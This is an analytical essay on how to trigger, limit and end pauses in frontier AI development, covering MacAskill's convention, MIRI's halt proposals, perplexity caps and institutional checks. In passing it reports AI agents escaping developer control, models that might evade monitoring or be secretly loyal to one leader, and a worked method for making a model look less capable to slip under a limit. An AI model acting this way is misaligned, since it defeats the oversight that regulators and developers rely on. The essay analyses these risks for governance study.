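When change is gradual, no particular day stands out as the time to act. Each AI model is somewhat better than the one before, and a government that tolerated last month's model has little reason to object to this month's. Even a large change of pace is hard to see while it is happening. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. On METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, the acceleration was smaller, about 40 per cent, and came in October. Analysts worked out both dates afterwards, and the dates differ by six months.

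William MacAskill argues that a defined threshold would turn the gradual onset of an intelligence explosion into a single event, its official start. Politicians could respond to that event, campaigners could rally around it, and think tanks would have a reason to prepare for it. Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as is a voting age of eighteen, but a fixed age saves election officials from having to judge each voter's maturity.

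### The parts of a trigger

American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. This simple trigger halted trading four times in March 2020. Its designers had to decide what to measure, who confirms that the threshold has been crossed, what happens automatically, how long that lasts and how it ends. Their answers work well because nobody disputes the level of the index and an unnecessary halt does little harm. Each of these decisions is harder for designers of an AI trigger.

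Thresholds need a measure that changes before the harm occurs and can still register a change years later. Many AI benchmarks fail the second requirement. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9 per cent. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 per cent in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting results. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent. If a government had set its trigger at 95 per cent, no such model would have set it off, however capable.

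Certification raises a conflict of interest because the company that trains a model knows the most about it and also loses the most from a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Dario Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. An outside panel has less to lose but depends on the company for information.

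In November 2026, Anthropic adopted an automatic waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models. Nobody has to show first that the model is dangerous, which removes one source of argument, although Anthropic still decides which models count. The length is a compromise, as Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and he says the company may lengthen the wait over time. The 14 days keep Anthropic from immediately using a new model to develop its successor, but evaluators may need longer to find out what the model can do.

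Anthropic's wait ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. A pause can instead end when someone meets a condition, such as proving that a safeguard works, but if nobody meets it, the pause becomes a permanent ban. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it, is a reasonable compromise. It forces a decision when the pause is due to end and puts the burden on those who want to extend it.

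### The intelligence explosion convention

In work in progress that Forethought published in February 2026, MacAskill proposes a trigger for governing the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and macroeconomic statistics, would decide whether the explosion had begun. The United States would commit in advance to pause development of the most capable AI models for one month if the panel decided that it had. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try anything aggressive, such as stealing model weights. The delegates would contribute ideas, but MacAskill expects the United States would probably still be in charge, as it was when it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

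Some of the convention's treaties might restrict further AI development, either directly or by limiting energy use, and settle whether many people or only a few may have superintelligence. Others would deal with the rights of digital beings, new weapons, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Delegates might also have to decide who owns the deuterium in the oceans, which fusion power could make valuable. MacAskill wants one convention to cover these issues because they will arise at about the same time and affect one another. A general convention could also take up problems that nobody has thought of yet.

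The panel would have to time its vote carefully. If it waited too long, AI might already be able to take over, or one country might be strong enough to ignore threats from all the others. If it acted too early, politicians would not believe that an explosion was near, and AI would be less useful for advising the delegates. There may be no date that avoids both problems. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and METR had found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. AI agents had already escaped their developer's control. No government had appointed a panel by then, though one might reasonably have been voting already.

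MacAskill gives three reasons why the country in the lead might pause, even though it could gain overwhelming power by pressing on. Pausing would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it. Its political leaders will be uneasy about an upheaval that could unseat them, and ideology, as well as national interest, influences their decisions.

American policy in the autumn of 2026 mostly supports the objection. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms for AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). However, his administration took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes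 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But even Amodei, who wants the whole industry to slow down, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Anthropic, however, has already accepted a delay longer than a month, postponing the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is much narrower than MacAskill's pause because it covers only one stage of work on one generation of models, but it is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up time in a close race.

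The smaller a developer's lead, the larger the share of it a pause uses up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a month's pause would use up about a sixth of the American lead. If only some American companies paused for a month, their order could reverse, so a law would have to stop them all on the same day.

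Another objection is that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. MacAskill replies that it might choose to comply anyway, and that the treaties could include their own means of enforcement, such as a rule that further AI development must go through an international collaboration. The possibility of voluntary compliance will not reassure a government that distrusts the United States. An enforcement rule could, but only if the collaboration controlled the necessary chips and models before the pause ended, because otherwise American companies could resume work on their own.

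One month also looks short for negotiating several treaties. MacAskill cites four agreements that worked better than the League of Nations or the United Nations, and the quickest of them, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, took about nine months of formal negotiation. He expects delegates to do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with constitutional conventions, and would let the convention extend its own term.

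The month-long pause could also be too long if the closest rival were only weeks behind, and MacAskill concedes that the plan might fail if the leader had only a small lead. The pause could start too late if AI went from the threshold to superintelligence within days. MacAskill would reduce that risk by starting the pause as soon as AI crossed the threshold, before any delegates had travelled. He thinks an intelligence explosion would most likely last several months or a few years, and considers one lasting days or weeks very unlikely.

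MacAskill sees no significant downside to holding the convention if progress is slower than he expects. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, writing that governments might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually. Or the panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The reader also thought that some countries might promise larger concessions because they never expected to have to make them. That would help negotiators reach an agreement, but those governments would probably try to get out of it when the panel made its decision.

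The alternative MacAskill takes most seriously is to write substantive rules for all these subjects now. He prefers a later convention because delegates would know more, have better AI advisers and face less disbelief. He also expects a planned convention to encourage governments to pass more rules beforehand. This is plausible, but people often put off work that has no deadline.

### Halting on demand and halting by treaty

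MacAskill's plan requires countries to check that others have paused, which none can yet do reliably. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building that ability first. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and regard human extinction as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI development worldwide on demand. They hope governments will use it for a halt that might last decades, but they argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to stop.

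Barnett and Scher would start the halt when there is enough political will. This is not strictly a trigger, because nobody has defined how much will is enough or what would demonstrate it. Governments could build the whole Off Switch and then fail to agree on using it. They could reduce that risk by having the decision of MacAskill's panel activate the Off Switch.

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, propose a treaty that would impose the halt directly. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the ban would cover new training runs as large as some already completed,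 though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

Inspectors could enforce the limit by monitoring chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that come from a small number of suppliers. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. A developer with 16 hidden chips could therefore evade the approval process for smaller runs, but could hardly complete a banned run in a useful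 time.

The table compares the two proposals.

| | Off Switch | Superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt | A political decision, with no defined threshold | The treaty taking effect, after which the FLOP limits apply |
| Verification | Monitoring of specialised chips, with many details left to further research | Chip tracking, inspectors with physical access, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers |
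| What ends the halt | Justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk | The ability to develop superintelligence safely |
| Admitted costs | Hard to set up; an incomplete strategy; slower benefits from AI; some risk of harmful lock-in | Lost benefits from AI; losses for industry and investors; the end of the American lead; possible leaks of secrets; some openings for authoritarian rule |

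Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation, because developers can train a more capable model each year with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre because a few people can do it in private. They admit that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

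Both proposals also leave unclear how the halt would end. Somebody would have to certify that superintelligence had become safe to build, and nobody has a test for that. A public statement in late 2025 called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Supporters of the treaty could use those two conditions, but scientists might never reach a consensus, and a halt meant to be temporary could then become permanent. Bostrom might count that as an existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept a halt lasting decades because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

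### Perplexity and the choice of measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a measure that reflects better algorithms as well as more computation (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

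Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the token that actually came at position *i*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

and its perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses rewards to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

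In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They tied the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, and would let later limits loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Their proposal therefore includes a measure and a rough condition for raising the limit, but no defined threshold that would set off an agreed response.

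Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published his company's figures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives some of his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model.

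Perplexity also failed to reflect a long period of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Models learned to reason through hard problems during those years, and a limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity might have stopped very little of that work. Perplexity improves quickly among the later models on the graph, so a limit would probably slow development more now.

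In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He found that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier. If leading companies' private models behave the same way, which he calls far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress.

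People also distort a measure once something important depends on it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Under a perplexity limit, a developer would want its model to look worse than it was. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that actually occur.

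An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer could use a milder one. Suppose a limit forbids any perplexity below 3, and a new model has an average loss of 1.0, which is a perplexity of about 2.7. The developer trains it to give the right token far too low a probability in one case out of a hundred, adding 20 to the loss each time. The average loss rises to 1.2 and the perplexity to about 3.3, which is high enough to comply, while the model predicts the other 99 per cent of tokens as well as before.

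Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain suspicious models briefly to see whether hidden abilities appear. They admit that some cases would be unclear, because a company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and either change could also raise perplexity.

A limit can cause harm even if nobody cheats. Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they could not yet use. If a company later broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods and passed them on, capabilities could jump.

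Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a delay is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and that developers could improve a weak standard after adopting it. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise argues that AI's share of the work of building new models, and people's ability to monitor them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. These measures would cover much of what perplexity misses, but designers would then need a rule for what to do when they give conflicting results.

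### False alarms and missed crossings

Suppose regulators regularly check whether AI has crossed a dangerous threshold, and it has in 5 per cent of checks. Their indicator detects 90 per cent of real crossings and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other checks. In 1,000 checks, it will detect 45 of the 50 real crossings. It will also give 95 false alarms, because there are 950 checks with no crossing. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, will be real.

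The table shows what happens if regulators add a second indicator with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Rule for acting | Real crossings caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Both of two indicators | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Either of two indicators | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |

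Requiring both indicators to cross their thresholds before acting makes an alarm much more believable, but regulators then miss 19 per cent of real crossings, compared with 10 per cent using one indicator. Acting on either indicator reduces the misses to 1 per cent but nearly doubles the false alarms.

The right rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does *M* units. Over 1,000 checks, requiring both indicators leads to 9.5*M* + 9.5 units of harm, and acting on either leads to 0.5*M* + 180.5. These are equal when *M* is 19. Regulators should wait for both indicators if a missed crossing is less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and act on either if it is more. The figure is 19 because an alarm from one indicator and silence from the other cancel out when the two are equally good, which leaves the original 5 per cent chance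 of a real crossing, or odds of 19 to 1 against.

Missing a crossing is clearly worse than a false alarm when the action is brief and the danger is permanent. An unnecessary one-month pause would cost AI companies a good deal of money and delay some useful research. A missed crossing could end in human extinction, so regulators should probably order a pause if either alarm goes off. But with monthly checks and one indicator, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any real crossing is about 72 per cent. After several unnecessary pauses, governments might stop acting on the trigger.

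A false alarm is worse than a missed one when the response is itself catastrophic or very hard to undo. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. An automatic nuclear response would have killed millions of people. A decades-long halt to AI is far less extreme, but it could delay cures for many people and leave governments with powers they would not give up. Regulators should therefore require more evidence for a long halt than for a short one.

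The speed of the transition also matters, because a later check may catch what an earlier one missed. If errors are independent from month to month, regulators who require both indicators will miss the same crossing twice in a row only 3.6 per cent of the time. A month's delay would hardly matter for radical life extension, because the political danger would take decades to build up. But in an intelligence explosion, AI might make most of a year's progress between monthly checks.

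One sensible design uses two levels. An alarm from one indicator starts a limited response, such as an outside audit or a 14-day wait, and an alarm from a second indicator starts the full pause. In practice the indicators will share some errors, especially if both rely on tests run by the same company. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 46 per cent of joint alarms are real, even if the two together detect as many crossings as before. MacAskill's expert panel could serve as the second indicator, but only if its members had evidence besides the benchmarks that triggered its meeting.

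## Who holds authority, and how it is limited and revised

A body with the power to halt AI development worldwide could prevent a catastrophe. It could also use its inspectors against political opponents, or refuse to lift a halt because doing so would make the body less important. Its designers have to decide who controls it, what limits its power, and how the public can take that power back.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

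Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the best-known case for a very strong authority. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck.

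Building a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to build one. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long and could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

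According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law;
- the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital national interests are at stake;
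- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any outcome at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

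The remedy depends on who would do the damage. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, two frightened governments might start a war that neither wanted, and only an authority above them could reliably prevent it. If anyone could make the weapon at home, states would need to intercept nearly every attempt. They would also need a global authority, because one country that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone.

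Bostrom illustrates this kind of policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officers can send a drone or a police unit when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Building it would take many years, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A government that wanted this protection would have to build the system before it knew of any need for it, and leave most of it switched off.

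Bostrom acknowledges that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler switches the system on. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before it can operate, and showing officials only the information they need. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger.

Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is at least 8,200 people today. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, that would be about 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for each real threat. If it also missed 0.1 per cent of the real threats, about eight people would go undetected, which would be too many if one person could destroy civilisation.

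### Objections to the hypothesis and its remedies

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The historical record cannot settle whether technology is having this effect. No civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own invention, but only members of a surviving civilisation could make this observation.

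Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the political language as well as the surveillance. Governments have long used threats to national security to justify exceptional measures. If "humanity" replaces the nation, somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are, and they fear that a global security elite would present its own interests as everyone's. A risk is also vaguer and more distant than an enemy army, so an emergency declared over a risk may have no obvious end. Their objection concerns how people use power, and it would apply even if the hypothesis were true.

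In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that oppression produces people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that the effect would be modest. Bostrom thinks a new weapon might be about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million or everyone alive. On that assumption, halving the number of willing attackers would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, and doubling it through oppression would add a similar amount.

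Ćirković's more useful proposal is a map of possible technologies that would help researchers identify the dangerous ones in advance. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research without intruding on most people's privacy. Bostrom also favours targeted measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. But he regards these measures as partial protection, since they cover only dangers that somebody has foreseen.

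### One authority, a treaty body or many bodies

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, avoid recommending any one political system. They ask which qualities of government would become more important than usual if superintelligence were on its way, whatever a person's political views. Several of their criteria bear directly on who should hold authority:

- **Speed and decisiveness:** someone can make decisions quickly and carry them out worldwide, or can slow the technology until institutions keep up.
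- **Conditional stabilisation:** if only drastic measures would prevent a catastrophe, someone can take them in time.
- **Adaptability:** people can change laws and norms to fit new circumstances.
- **Continuity:** the transition keeps order and does not concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary.
- **Understanding:** the people in charge have good judgement and grasp the technology.

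Some of these criteria conflict. An authority that could impose its decisions on the whole world within days would do well on speed but badly on continuity, because it would concentrate power. If governments can slow the technology, which is the second half of the speed criterion, they can avoid this conflict by using institutions that share power widely and take longer to decide.

A single central authority might also arise without anyone planning it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill notes that the board of a project to build superintelligence would decide whom the system obeys. If AI then did nearly all the world's work, that board could become something like a world government. He would prefer a project shared by several countries, or a single-country project with power widely distributed inside it. Countries other than the leading one also have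 some bargaining power now, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry.

A treaty body gets its power from member states, and how quickly it acts depends on whether they agree. In August 1990 the United Nations Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The veto protects powerful states from a hostile majority, but it also stops the Council from acting against the states most able to cause a global catastrophe.

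The third design divides authority among many overlapping bodies. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom called such arrangements polycentric, meaning they have several centres of decision. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described villages and associations that had successfully managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, some for centuries, without a central ruler or private ownership. Larger systems often worked in layers, with local groups inside regional ones.

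Elinor Ostrom's findings show that people can avoid ruining a shared resource without a central power to stop them. The findings apply less well to existential risk. The groups in her main cases had between 50 and 15,000 members, who could usually see what their neighbours were doing, whereas AI developers can hide their work. Extinction is also irreversible, while an overused pasture can often recover.

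| | Central authority | Treaty body | Many overlapping bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Fast if the main states agree, otherwise very slow | Fast locally, slow for joint action |
| Resistance to capture | Weak, since one takeover is enough | Better, since rivals watch each other, though strong members may dominate | Strong against a single takeover, weaker against an industry that lobbies everywhere |
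| If one part fails | Everything may fail | A major state can wreck the agreement by leaving | The others carry on, but the danger may escape through the gap |

Whether overlapping bodies are safer than a single one depends on whether each can block a dangerous project. Suppose there are five regulators, and a reckless developer has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each one, independently of the rest. If the developer needs approval from all five, its chance of success is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. If it needs approval from only one, its chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. With a single world regulator that is equally easy to capture, its chance is 10 per cent.

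National regulation of AI mostly resembles the 41 per cent case, where one regulator's approval is enough, since a developer can often move to a more permissive country. Requiring every regulator's approval would prevent this, but it would also block more useful projects. If each of the five regulators wrongly refused 10 per cent of useful projects, together they would block 41 per cent. Their mistakes would probably be less independent than the example assumes, because they would read the same evidence and hear from the same lobbyists. A reasonable compromise is to let any one regulator order a short halt and require most of them to agree before extending it.

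### The case for studying the problem first

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Scott Wallsten, head of the Washington think tank the Technology Policy Institute, says he thinks nobody yet understands AI competition well enough to choose between such designs. He wants a new research body with no authority. About fourteen resident scholars would study how companies and states compete, which agreements inspectors could verify, and whether existing rules change anyone's behaviour. He models it on the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s. He admits that RAND influenced policy without democratic oversight and that its assumptions about rational behaviour contributed to disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam.

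Most of Wallsten's design is meant to keep the new body independent. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed its mission, less than two years after founding it. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre, in 2024. Wallsten would therefore keep the new body outside government and universities, and away from capital cities. AI companies could pay for it with an irrevocable endowment of $250 million, which would yield about $12 million a year, but they would get no board seats. If its work had not influenced any decisions after five years, its trustees should redesign or close it.

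Wallsten raises several objections to his own argument:

- Regulation may entrench the largest companies, because they can best afford to comply.
- Controlling AI may require control over computing in general, which few people would accept.
- Governments might do better to adapt institutions they already understand, such as those for aviation safety.
- Several research bodies might produce better ideas than one.
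- If nobody can define the problem, there may be no single problem to solve.

He replies that his scholars could study each objection, and that $12 million a year is little to risk. The cost argument is persuasive, but it supports research in general more than this body. His claim that the scholars would not need access to companies' models is doubtful. One of their tasks would be to judge whether safety policies constrain developers, and METR's reviewers lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring only after they saw examples that the company had withheld from the public. A decade of research could also finish too late, though governments can pay for it without waiting for its results.

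### Limits on power

The designers of a body can limit its authority in several ways. Each limit is meant to prevent a particular failure, but officials have found a way around each of them.

Separating functions stops an organisation from judging its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. A ruling party can get around the separation by appointing loyalists to every body. MacAskill warns that AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one leader, and if the same model did the work of a regulator, its inspectors and the courts, their formal separation would do little to keep them independent. He wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and he wants several branches of government to oversee its use.

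Independent appointment and funding prevent politicians or companies from punishing a regulator for an unwelcome decision. Opponents can respond by leaving posts empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needed three members to hear a case, and it stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would prevent this, but it would also give the members' allies a reason to delay replacing them. The founders' choices also need scrutiny because, as Wallsten notes, political influence over an agency is usually strongest during its initial design.

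If a regulator has to publish the reasons for its decisions, outsiders can detect favouritism and bad evidence. Officials can evade this duty by publishing vague boilerplate or declaring their reasons secret. For years a secret American court approved the collection of nearly everyone's telephone records under its own reading of a surveillance law. The public learned of this in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. A regulator can legitimately keep some information about weapons secret, but it can still show its full reasons to outsiders with security clearance and publish the legal rule it applied.

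Judicial review keeps an authority within its legal powers if judges get honest evidence and are willing to question claims about security. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 2011 the Justice Department admitted that its lawyers had withheld an intelligence report that undermined the government's case. Courts are also slow. A judge who takes a year to rule on a 30-day emergency order can compensate people but is too late to stop the order, so a court that supervises a fast-moving authority needs its own technical staff and short deadlines.

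All of these checks depend on information that often only insiders have. Whistleblower laws let employees report concealed dangers without losing their jobs, but employers can use contracts to evade these laws. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. A government can void such contracts, but it also has to give employees a safe place to report classified or dangerous information, because publishing it could cause the harm the employees want to prevent.

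These limits slow an authority down, which matters most in an emergency. South Africa's constitution deals with this by making emergency powers harder to extend than to start. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, later ones need 60 per cent, and each can last at most three months. An authority's power to halt AI development could work in the same way.

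### How long an institution should last

Limits on power can fail, so people also need chances to change or abolish the institution itself. A sunset clause puts the burden on the institution's supporters, who have to renew it before it expires. Scheduled reviews and amendment thresholds put the burden on critics instead. A review requires people to examine the institution but leaves it in place if they do nothing, and an amendment threshold, such as a two-thirds majority, lets them change it at any time if enough of them agree.

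Scheduled reviews are the easiest to ignore. The United Nations Charter required the General Assembly to consider, by its tenth annual session, holding a conference to review the Charter. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold one at a suitable time, but it never has. Sunset clauses at least force a vote, but the vote can make a temporary power permanent. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

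High amendment thresholds protect bad rules as well as good ones, and they do little to stop a large enough majority. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won about 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary and slightly more than two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to replace the whole constitution.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that major new laws and institutions should be explicitly temporary. Advanced AI could make it possible to enforce a commitment indefinitely, so a mistake made now might be permanent. He suggests requiring reauthorisation after, say, 20 years. Because a great deal could happen in that time during an intelligence explosion, he also suggests a limit based on the amount of computation performed. He thinks temporary rules especially suit questions that people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources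 in space.

MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed only interim agreements in 1964. Negotiations for permanent agreements began in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated. Intelsat is a single success in a field where nobody feared extinction, but the reasoning applies widely, because a government risks less by accepting terms it can renegotiate.

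Forethought also quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Jefferson got the number from mortality tables, which showed that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later. If people stopped ageing, the same reasoning would allow laws to last far longer.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that national constitutions written since 1789 had a median life of about 19 years, close to what Jefferson recommended. Those that lasted longer tended to be more detailed, easier to amend, and more inclusive of the public and its political groups. These are correlations, and stable countries may find it easier to write inclusive constitutions. The results still count against the belief that an institution lasts longer if its founders make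 it nearly impossible to change. They also suggest that a treaty meant to restrain AI for a century should not depend on any one country's constitution surviving that long.

The right interval between renewals depends on how well voters can tell a good institution from a captured one. Suppose that at each vote a good institution has a 90 per cent chance of renewal and a captured one 70 per cent.

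| Time between votes | Votes in a century | Good institution survives | Captured institution survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 5 years | 20 | 12% | 0.08% |

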